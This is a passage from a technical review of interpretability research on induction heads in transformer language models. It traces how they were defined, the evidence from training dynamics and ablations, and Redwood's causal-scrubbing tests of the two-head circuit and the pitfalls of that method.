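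If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both tests by chance. Seven passed, but most of the top prefix-matching heads were not among the top copiers. Those heads may still copy, because the cut-off is relative and the copying score in this study measured how much a head directly raised the logit of the right token, compared with 512 random tokens. A head that affects the prediction only through later layers would score low.

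Chen and colleagues wanted to find the training examples that lead small Pythia models to form induction heads. Their method estimates how much each example changes a chosen measure of a head, and they compared two measures. The first, prefix matching, covers only the head's attention, so it depends only on the query and key matrices. The second covers the whole head, including the value and output matrices, by measuring how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

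Chen and colleagues then trained models with extra copies of the examples that each version ranked highest. The examples chosen with the whole-head probe had the stronger effect on induction. They concluded that prefix matching alone doesn't capture what an induction head does. Elsewhere in the study, they mainly measured success by the prefix-matching score. If they did so here too, then even the attention pattern developed better when they selected examples partly by the head's output. This is probably because training reinforces attention to the right place only if the head's output then improves the prediction.

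This result concerns the choice of training data and does not show that the prefix-matching score picks the wrong heads. Another experiment in the same study supports the score. Chen and colleagues removed an induction head from Pythia-14M at many points in training and measured how much the correct token's logit fell on sequences where "A B C" appeared once and "A B" appeared again later. The head's contribution rose during the same period as its prefix-matching score, and the two measures ranked the training runs in the same order. Attention was therefore a good proxy for the head's effect, though the experiment covered only one head in a very small model.

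An induction head can attend more to the right place while the model as a whole gets worse at copying. In a 12-layer model, Fittschen and colleagues replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its average over text. The prefix-matching score of an induction head rose from 0.70 to 0.80, but the model's loss on copying also rose, from 6.2 to 7.8.

### From random tokens to ordinary text

Models don't normally read sequences of random tokens, so some researchers also test heads on natural text. Tom Lieberum did this in a replication he contributed to the paper by Olsson and colleagues, using a long passage from Harry Potter with the first paragraph repeated. In one head of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, virtually every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time. This shows that the pattern also appears in natural text, although the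 repetition was still word for word.

Xu used web text without deliberate repetition and kept the positions where the next token had already appeared earlier. That condition is looser than induction. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat", the last "cat" qualifies and would be a case of induction, since "cat" also followed "the" earlier. But a repeated word qualifies even if it followed a different token the first time. Tightening the filter would help, but it wouldn't rule out predictions from memory.

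### One name for two definitions

"Induction head" can now mean two things. In the 2021 sense, it is the second half of a particular mechanism, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys. In the 2022 sense, it is any head with the right attention and output on repeated random tokens, whatever mechanism produces them. Olsson and colleagues' evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning in large models concerns heads with high scores, and the team had not traced what fed into those heads in the large models. A writer who introduces induction heads through the two-head circuit and then cites this evidence can wrongly suggest that it applies to that circuit.

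A high score is compatible with more than one kind of wiring. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, point out that the matching and copying scores don't explain how a head works internally, and set out two mechanisms that lead to the same attention. One is the K-composition circuit of 2021. The other uses Q-composition:

1. At the second "zib", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "zib" and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream.
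2. The induction head turns this record into a query for the position that comes just after 1.
3. The key at "lor" carries its own position, 2, so it matches the query, and the head attends to "lor" and copies it.

The K-composition circuit changes the key at "lor", while this one changes the query at "zib". Both can produce a perfect prefix-matching score. Removing the previous-token head would break the first circuit but not the second.

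The score may also capture only part of what a head does. On random tokens, only repetition helps much with prediction, so a head that does something more complicated in ordinary text might perform induction there because nothing else is useful. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that met their definition also seemed to do more abstract kinds of matching. They took this as a sign that induction heads could explain much of in-context learning. The finding also means that "induction" only partly describes those heads.

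The best argument for the 2022 definition is that researchers can apply it to any transformer, since it requires only the attention patterns and the heads' outputs. Lieberum used it to find candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other groups had trained. Fittschen and colleagues could use the attention test even on models whose embeddings they had just replaced with random ones, because the test doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson and colleagues also used the definition to compare models of very different sizes. They found that the induction heads were in the last layer of their small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the layers in their 24- and 40-layer models.

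Under a purely mechanistic definition, researchers couldn't say whether a large model has induction heads until they had worked out its circuits. Applying the definition strictly would be awkward even in the small models, where some induction heads didn't fit the minimal circuit exactly. A behavioural definition leaves the mechanism open to investigation and lets researchers compare heads that do the same thing in different ways.

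This defence justifies using the score to find heads, but not to infer the circuit. Crosbie and Shutova accept this distinction, calling the heads they study "behavioural" induction heads and writing that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification. Much of the confusion goes away if "induction head" refers to the behaviour and "induction circuit" to the components that produce it.

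## 2022: the first tests against behaviour, in training and by removal

Olsson and colleagues had a definition of induction heads that worked on any transformer, so they could ask whether these heads affected model behaviour. They proposed that induction heads might carry out most of the in-context learning in large models. Literal copying could hardly account for that much, so they suggested that the same heads also make looser matches, predicting something like B after something like A because a similar pair appeared earlier. They tested the proposal by following models through training, changing the architecture and removing heads.

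### The in-context learning score

In-context learning often means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as when a model sees three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the fall in loss as a text goes on. They ran each model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and calculated:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

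A higher score means that the model gains more from the 450 tokens between positions 50 and 500. Their paper also subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the same values negative. Scores are in nats, the natural-log unit of loss. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

This score doesn't depend on a choice of task, but it also doesn't show which abilities produced the improvement, which could come from copying a name or working out the topic. Because the score is a difference, it can also go up just because predictions at token 50 get worse.

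### An abrupt change early in training

The 34 models included small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and a full-scale series with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. One-layer models showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues called the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. (For the small models, they elsewhere put it at 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

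The phase change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster. Few abilities do this, because the curve averages over so many tokens. Learning arithmetic, for instance, would hardly change it.

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions from before and after the change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The models got much better at finishing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error is good evidence of induction, since a general improvement in reading would not make a model worse at predicting a new name.

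The timing evidence is weaker for the large models. The team saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, one each time the number of training steps doubled. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so it contains about one snapshot. With snapshots that far apart, two changes could seem to coincide even if one came well before the other.

The steady score after the phase change is also easy to misread. Small and large models all ended up near 0.4, although large models predict better at every position. Most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so a score that starts at token 50 misses it. Predictions at token 50 also keep improving during training, which probably makes a further gain of 0.4 nats harder to achieve. Other mechanisms could therefore take over part of the work while the score stays flat, and later studies found turnover among the heads.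 Olsson and colleagues so considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

### Smeared keys

Even perfect timing would not show that the heads caused the improvement. A stronger test came from the blended keys that let one-layer models learn in context, which Olsson and colleagues called smeared keys. Each head learns one extra number, *s*, between 0 and 1, which sets the blend:

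new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

(In the paper, *s* is σ(α), where α is the learned parameter and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.)

In the earlier example, "zib lor fen zib", if *s* is close to 0, the key at "lor" is almost the same as the first "zib"'s key, so a query for "zib" matches it. The value at "lor" hasn't changed, so the head still copies "lor". This lets one head do what normally takes two heads in different layers.

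The smeared-key experiment changes whether and when the circuit can form while keeping the training data the same, so it can show whether the ability developed because the circuit formed. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint.

In deeper models, the experiment should also move the whole improvement earlier if induction heads were the main mechanism, but only part of it if they were one of several. In-context learning formed earlier in two-layer models with smeared keys than in the controls, and one-layer models also went through the phase change.

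The one-layer result is the more convincing of the two. Each model was trained only once, so luck could partly explain a shift in timing, but it is less likely to explain the appearance of an ability that one-layer models otherwise lack. Still, blended keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose, not just induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but they rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

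### Removing heads one at a time

For the small models, the team also removed every head in turn, at many points in training, more than 50,000 removals in all. They used a form of zero ablation that keeps the attention patterns fixed:

1. Run the intact model on a text and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the saved patterns.
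3. Compare the losses from the second run with those of the intact model.

The removed head no longer affects what later heads write, but it still influences where they attend. In a model without MLPs, removing a head this way is the same as subtracting every term that contains it from the logits, apart from the effect of normalisation.

The procedure isolates what a head contributes through its output, but it can miss the head's effect on where later heads attend. Suppose the previous-token head is removed. In an ordinary ablation, the induction head would stop finding "lor", and the prediction would fail. With saved patterns, the induction head still attends to "lor" and copies it, so the previous-token head looks unnecessary even though the attention pattern depends on it. These removals therefore test induction heads but not the complete induction circuit.

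In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues also compared how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change with how it changed when they removed a head. Removing an induction head tended to reverse the changes in loss that had occurred during the phase change.

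Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the earlier text. If removing a head damages the model's use of general knowledge, the earlier text has more to contribute, so the score can rise even though the model gets worse.

Olsson and colleagues found two exceptions that they could not explain. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that developed late in training had an effect similar to reversing the phase change, even though it was not an induction head. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others.

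Removals are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because zeroing a head may disrupt an MLP that depends on its usual output, and overlap between heads can hide a head's contribution. The team ran no removals on the full-scale models. The computation required grows faster than model size, because larger models have more heads to remove and each run takes longer.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) later added the control that these removals lacked. It zeroed the head with the highest prefix-matching score in small open models and compared the loss of copying ability with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, removing the top-scoring head reduced copying more than removing any of the 24. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant, although the top heads there also had high scores. Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced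 copying about as much as removing the head, or more. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that copying depends much on that one head, and a large effect from removing the head doesn't mean that copying depends mainly on attention.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test on two-layer attention-only models. He replaced the heads' attention with the idealised version that the theory describes, rather than removing the heads. Attention to exactly the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution to the loss. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) preserved about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution in these very small models therefore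 came from something other than the idealised pattern.

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence by model type, taking the best argument available for each claim:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

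The claim that attracted the most interest, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has the least direct support.

### Heads that also translate and classify

To find examples of looser matching, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads in their 40-layer model that passed the tests on random tokens and also did something more abstract. They described three:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
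|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps translate | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches categories | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head worked on a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model processed the German version, the head attended to the words in the other versions whose meaning came next. Its attention followed a rough diagonal, departing from it where the word order differed. The head didn't always directly raise the logit of the correct German word, perhaps because later layers had to process its output first. This could also explain its low copying score, which measures only direct effects.

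For the third head, the team invented a labelling task in which a month and an animal had the label 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. To label "January bird", the head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which has the same categories, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. It put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had attended evenly to earlier labels.

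Olsson and colleagues offered two explanations for why one head would both copy literally and match more abstractly. The head may always match by similarity, with exact repetition being the case where the similarity is perfect. Or it may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. For example, if an earlier layer represents an English word and its French equivalent in nearly the same way, the ordinary matching step will treat them as a repeat.

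They rated these examples only as evidence of plausibility. They had picked the heads for their interesting behaviour and had not shown that the model's translations would get worse without them. The examples make it plausible that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in large models, but give little evidence of how much.

### A shared cause

The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues took most seriously is that a model learns composition in general during the phase change. Many kinds of composition could then appear together, and induction would only be the easiest to recognise. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for the other kinds, which together might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

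This would explain why the heads and the score rise together in every model with at least two layers, and why neither changes much in one-layer models, where no head can read another's output.

A one-layer model with smeared keys gains in-context learning even though it has no composition between attention layers. The improvement therefore doesn't require a general ability to pass information from head to head. This doesn't rule out a role for other kinds of composition in a 40-layer model, which has room for them.

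*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in a small synthetic task. The study uses 19 numbers to describe a transformer's training, and three of them together form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than when all 19 could change. The head did not need anything else to develop alongside it in this task, though a task this simple leaves little for other mechanisms to do.

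In larger models, at least one other change in attention happens at a very different time from the formation of induction circuits. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks induction circuits and attention sinks, which are heads that send most of their attention to the first token. In two models with about a billion active parameters each, trained on the same web data, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. The sinks were only halfway to theirs at 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in the other. This gap is only weak evidence against the rival explanation, because sinks are not the kind of composition it involves.

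### Changing the data instead of the model

Smeared keys change the architecture. Researchers can also change the training data, which make the circuit useful for prediction. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) did this with natural text in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They selected training passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping passage length and the number of passages per training step constant. More repetition made prefix-matching scores climb faster and end higher, but it didn't significantly change when they began to rise. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

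Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, chose the data by looking inside the model. Their model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. For each head and each token of training text, they estimated a susceptibility, which predicts how the head would respond if that token counted for slightly more in training. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the head's weights and calculated:

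susceptibility = −covariance of (overall loss) and (loss on this token − overall loss)

Each token then had 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet looked for the main directions along which these lists varied. The second direction separated tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", from most other tokens. It also separated the induction heads and the heads that feed them from the rest of the model.

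They used a token's position along this direction to set how much its loss counted during training. Tokens that strongly fitted the induction pattern got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens that didn't fit it kept a weight of 1, and intermediate tokens got weights in between. For each setting, they trained four models from different random starting points.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Normal training typically produced one induction head, sometimes two. Higher weights made them form earlier and with higher prefix-matching scores, and models with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so the intervention affected both parts of the circuit.

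The earlier formation may be compatible with what Aoyama and colleagues found, although the two results seem to conflict. A score that starts rising at the same time but climbs faster will pass any given level sooner. Wang and Murfet also intervened differently, changing the weight of individual tokens and leaving the passages unchanged.

*Patterning* shows that researchers can promote or suppress the circuit through the data, but it is a poor test of what the circuit does for in-context learning. A weight of 0 removes the reward for predicting repeated pairs by any method. If the model then predicts them badly, the cause may be the missing heads or a failure to learn other methods as well. Suppressing the induction pattern also somewhat changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

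Wang and Murfet also compared the loss of one model from each setting on the original data. The model trained with normal weights did best, and the one without induction training did worst. Emphasising repeated pairs strengthened the circuit but made the model slightly worse at ordinary text, presumably because it gave other tokens relatively less influence.

With the current method, estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. A simpler form of suppression already works on larger models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) drops repeated sequences from the training loss of models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to see which other in-context abilities develop.

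### When the ability appears across training runs

Since Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, they couldn't tell how much the timing of the phase change depended on chance. Aoyama and colleagues found that it depended heavily on how the training was set up. They fitted this formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

training steps until induction heads emerge ≈ 570,000 ÷ (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)

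If the model sees 16 passages per step (the batch size), each 1,024 tokens long (the context length), induction heads should emerge after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference, which fits the similar timing Olsson and colleagues saw in models of very different sizes.

The formula underestimates how many tokens the small models of 2022 saw before their phase change. It predicts about 0.4 billion, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion. These models trained on about a million tokens per step, in passages of 8,192 tokens, which are longer than any Aoyama and colleagues tested. Other choices, such as the data or the learning-rate schedule, probably also matter.

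Aoyama and colleagues trained three models from different random starting points for each of six of their settings, and the timing varied little. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much more randomness. They used five sizes of the Pythia models, a public series with saved checkpoints, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. One task was to finish a repeated string of numbers. They counted a model as having the ability once the right token became its most likely answer.

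Some of the smaller models never learned the task in some runs, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Successful runs learned it at widely varying points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Even small models learned a simpler task early, which was to complete "atten" with "tion" after an earlier "attention".

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the contrast. A prefix-matching score averages a head's attention over many positions in random text. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the whole model got a single prompt right, and found that different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, even within one training run. An induction head may therefore form on a fairly regular schedule, but the model may not use it successfully on every prompt from then on.

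To find out what had been missing, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, saved a head's attention pattern, and substituted it for the same head's pattern in the earlier checkpoint. This is activation patching between two stages of training. They patched each head separately, ranked the heads by how much the right token's probability rose, and then patched the top 16 together.

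Patching the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. Since nothing else was patched, the earlier checkpoint could already largely turn the right attention into the right answer, but had not yet learned where to attend. In the number task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

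This is stronger evidence than the 2022 timing results that new attention patterns produce the new ability. However, the team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. The patch also supplies the finished match rather than the computation that produces it, so it doesn't show how the heads find the right token.

The heads also varied from prompt to prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts for the same copying task shared an average of 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The prompts shared ten in one run and two in another.

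## Late 2022: testing the textbook circuit one connection at a time

The removal experiments of Olsson and colleagues showed that small models need their induction heads, but not whether those heads get their information the way the textbook two-head circuit describes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing a circuit's connections and applied it to induction in a two-layer model. The textbook circuit accounted for about a third of what the induction heads contributed.

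### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing starts with a written hypothesis about which inputs each part of the model depends on. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the other inputs with ones from another text should not hurt the model's performance. The method makes all of these replacements at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

A hypothesis can also specify which property of an input matters. Suppose a model receives three numbers, and one component supposedly checks only whether the first is greater than 3. Changing the first number from 5 to 8 should not affect what that component contributes, and neither should changing the other two numbers. The method works backwards from the model's output and, for each component, draws a random replacement from all the inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

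The replacements are values from the model's own runs, as in resample ablation. Redwood preferred them to zeros and averages because treating a component as irrelevant means only that it carries no useful information about the particular text, and later layers may still need its output.

The induction hypotheses were simpler than this general scheme because they covered only which routes through the model matter, not what each component computes. Redwood paired each text with a single unrelated text, then used the real text as input for the routes in the hypothesis and the unrelated text as input for all the others. In "zib lor fen zib", for example, an induction head might receive the embedding of "lor" from the real text but the first-layer heads' output at that position from the unrelated text.

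### Choosing the heads and the test tokens

The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and was trained on web text. It used position to compute queries and keys but not values, so no head could copy a position into the residual stream. That rules out the circuit in which a duplicate-token head passes on the position of an earlier match.

Redwood found the heads by looking at plots of their attention patterns. For the second layer, the team used the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where the tokenizer splits each "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", an induction head should attend to an earlier "ley", and two heads did. In the first layer, one head mostly attended to the previous token, but sometimes to the current token or the start of the text.

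The team then listed tokens after which induction tends to help. They compared two simple predictors on every pair "A B" in their texts. One used only how often B follows A in general. The other adjusted that probability to the text so far:

logit of B = ln(P(B after A) ÷ P(not B after A)) + β × (m − n)

Here *m* is the number of times B has already followed A in this text, *n* is the number of times another token has followed A, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, "lor" might follow "zib" 1% of the time in general but in two of three earlier cases in this text. A β of 2 would then raise its probability to about 7%. A token went on the list if the second predictor's average loss after it was lower than the first's by at least a small margin.

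The test used every occurrence of the listed tokens, including those where induction gives the wrong answer, so it also covers what determines when the model copies.

### The percentage of loss recovered

The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these tokens. When the two induction heads received another text, the loss rose to 0.213, so they clearly mattered. The difference of 0.053 is what a hypothesis about their inputs has to explain:

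percentage recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) ÷ (0.213 − 0.160)

For instance, a loss of 0.1945 gives 0.0185 ÷ 0.053, or 35%. A hypothesis that scores 0% does no better than giving the induction heads the wrong text altogether. The result can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

(A loss of 0.160 would be implausibly low for such a small model if it were an average over the listed tokens alone. The average probably counted all other tokens as zero, which would not affect the percentages.)

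### The textbook circuit recovers 35%

Redwood divided the textbook circuit into three claims about the induction heads' inputs and tested each one separately:

- The values come only from the embedding of the attended token. This recovered 90%.
- The keys come only from the previous-token head, and only from what it moves from the position just before. This recovered 79%.
- The queries come only from the embedding of the current token. This recovered 51%.

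With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered 35%. The claim about queries was the weakest, although it looks like the safest part of the circuit because the current token is directly available to the head.

The joint figure is lower than any of the others because each separate test removes information from only one of the queries, keys and values, leaving the other two intact. In the joint test the losses compound, because a head has to find the right position and also copy correctly from it. Multiplying the three separate results gives 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51, or 36%, almost exactly the joint figure, so three claims that each look tolerable can together explain the behaviour poorly. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of every later joint result in the study.

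The result did not surprise specialists much. Redwood asked some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess the joint figure, and their guesses were roughly right.

### What the circuit left out

Redwood then loosened the hypothesis in stages, each time letting more of the real text through:

| Hypothesis | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
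| Textbook circuit | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| 1. Same tokens, through all first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens for keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads left unrestricted | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 4. Three of them treated as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement accounted for the substantial weight that many first-layer heads put on the current token. A head that attends from "zib" to itself adds a transformed copy of the "zib" embedding to the residual stream, and the induction heads apparently learned to use these copies along with the original. In the textbook test, the copies came from a random word in another text, so the query for "zib" was mixed with a query for something else. The refined version let every first-layer head pass on what it takes from the current token (for queries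 and values) or the previous one (for keys). The attention weights still came from the other text, so only the heads' average attention patterns could contribute. Even so, the joint figure rose from 35% to 62%.

The second refinement allowed for longer matches. In "Dursley", both "D" and "urs" come before "ley", and matching both gives stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than matching "urs" alone. Redwood let the keys and queries draw on the last three positions, and recovery rose to 76%. Three was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the gain. Scherlis's idealised attention rule had also improved when he added matches on two preceding tokens. The corrected composition diagram of Anthropic's two-layer model also suggests that heads use longer matches. In a February 2023 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the 2021 paper had appeared, Chris Olah, who had worked on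 that paper, cited Redwood's work as a more rigorous characterisation of induction heads.

The third refinement concerned heads that attend to copies of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, a first-layer head also attended to every earlier "Democratic". The copies all have the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current position. But the test took its attention weights from another text, where the repeats fell in different places, so a head that in practice attends only to "Democratic" might put only 30% of its weight on that token. Redwood removed the restrictions on three such heads and on the previous-token head when computing keys and queries, and recovery reached 91%.

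The fourth refinement kept most of this gain with a stricter hypothesis. Redwood rewrote the output of each same-token head as a sum:

actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + remainder

The first term came from the real text and the remainder from the other text. This recovered 97% for the queries, compared with 98% when the heads were unrestricted, which is good evidence that the induction heads' queries use these heads only as another source of the current token's identity. Recovery for the keys fell back to 91% because the previous-token head was restricted again, and recovery for queries and keys together was 86%.

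The remaining problem with the keys was partly that the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it attends from "ve" back to "I". After "a" or "an" it often attends two positions back, and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the full stop itself. Redwood used a few rules based on such exceptions to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and took attention weights only from positions of the same type. This raised the figure for the keys to 94% and the joint figure to 89%, although the team called the rules clearly somewhat wrong.

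Most of the improvement from 35% to 86% came from including additional routes for the same tokens. The first refinement added 27 percentage points this way, and the treatment of the same-token heads added 10. Matching on more tokens added the other 14. The split would probably have been different if Redwood had made the changes in another order. The results therefore support the basic algorithm of matching and then copying much better than they support the two-head wiring.

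The attention patterns had identified the right heads, since feeding those heads the wrong text raised the loss by a third. But the patterns had not shown all of the heads' inputs.

### A higher score can mean a weaker claim

Allowing more routes usually raises the recovery, and the hypothesis that every route matters scores 100% by definition. The drop from 91% to 86% was still progress, because the third refinement had let four heads do anything they normally do, and the fourth tied three of them to a definite role.

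Redwood was satisfied with the 91% recovery but not with how little the hypothesis ruled out, and wrote that none of its final hypotheses would be fully specific or fully understandable. The team preferred more specific explanations, other things being equal, but did not try to define specificity. Even the 86% hypothesis mostly covers where information comes from, since it includes three positions in the queries and keys without explaining how the heads combine them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposed statistical tests for circuits, including one for whether a circuit is minimal.

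### A follow-up on all tokens

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis at Redwood, apparently on the same model. Path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing in which a hypothesis is a list of important routes. It needs only two texts for each run, whereas causal scrubbing can draw new texts at every branch and can require computation that grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

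Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the test harder in two ways. They used all the tokens in 100,000 passages of web text instead of a list chosen for induction, and they took the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging. The 2022 percentages compare average losses, so if scrubbing raises the loss on one token by 0.5 and lowers it on another by 0.5, the average stays the same. The new measure gives 0.5 in this case. On this scale, 100% means that the loss stays the same on every token.

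The textbook circuit explained 28% by this measure, even with the previous-token head free to draw on any earlier token. The separate figures were 64% for values, 53% for keys and 49% for queries. Their product is only 17%, which differs from the 28% total because absolute changes don't compound in the same way as changes in average loss. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the total to 49%, and allowing longer matches raised it to 55%. Three tokens was again the shortest window that worked well.

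To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the patched model did better or worse than the original. In a profile of the bandleader Jon Batiste, "Newport Folk" appeared early on, so the original model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport". The next word was actually "Jazz", and the patched model had the lower loss there because it was worse at induction. But it did worse than the original when words such as "Newport" itself were repeated.

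Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that one of the two induction heads also attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as "Brazil" in one example, whatever the current token is. They called this parroting. It makes the head's attention depend partly on the identity of the attended token, which should hardly matter in the minimal circuit. When they let the head's keys depend on that token, the hypothesis explained 73.5%.

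Two subsets of the data support this account. On tokens chosen because induction tends to help, the hypothesis without parroting left 24% of the effect unexplained. On less common words that had appeared anywhere earlier in the text, it left 54%. Olsson and colleagues had warned that, on ordinary text, some heads merely copy plausible earlier tokens. Here a single head seems to do both this and induction, so the textbook circuit falls short partly because it is being used to explain both behaviours.

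### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, checked the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew exactly. One program added four digits from left to right. They tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders of addition, and the loss after scrubbing generally rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong.

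But the method could also accept false hypotheses. In the simplest example, the input is two bits and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The program just outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Under the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, which makes the output random and so also wrong half the time. The average loss doesn't change, so a completely wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. A similar example used a program that did much better than chance but always added 2 too much to a sum.

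Such cancellation is more likely when a model makes many errors, as a two-layer language model does, because scrubbing then has more room to improve some predictions while it worsens others. However, the artificial examples depend on exact symmetries, and Scheurer and colleagues made no claim about how often the problem occurs in trained networks. They advised looking at the loss on individual inputs, as researchers did when they used path patching to study induction a month later.

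The method can't distinguish between two procedures that always give the same output unless the hypothesis breaks them into steps. For example, if a hypothesis treats part of a model as a single component that sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting algorithm that part uses.

One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing replied that people should treat it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction is evidence against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't prove it. The same researcher suggested looking for the permitted replacements that hurt the model's performance most, instead of choosing replacements at random. In the two-bit example, the worst replacements would make every answer wrong and double the loss. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch the false hypotheses in their main examples, though they expected it to give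 less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Others asked why Redwood didn't compare the model's full outputs before and after scrubbing. Redwood replied that researchers often want to explain why a model does well on average, and that an explanation can do this without reproducing the random interference that makes some predictions slightly better and others slightly worse.

Redwood Research had itself warned that incomplete hypotheses might pass scrubbing. A model may contain heads that suppress copying when it would be a mistake. On texts where copying is right, these heads only hurt the model's predictions, so leaving them out of a hypothesis can inflate its score and hide the fact that it also omits something useful.

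These criticisms mostly concern false hypotheses that score highly, so they weaken the 86% result more than the 35% one. A low score can also mislead, as the same-token heads show. The idea that first-layer heads mainly pass on the identity of nearby tokens was largely right, but its first formal version scored lower because it also fixed the heads' attention weights.

### What does 35% mean?

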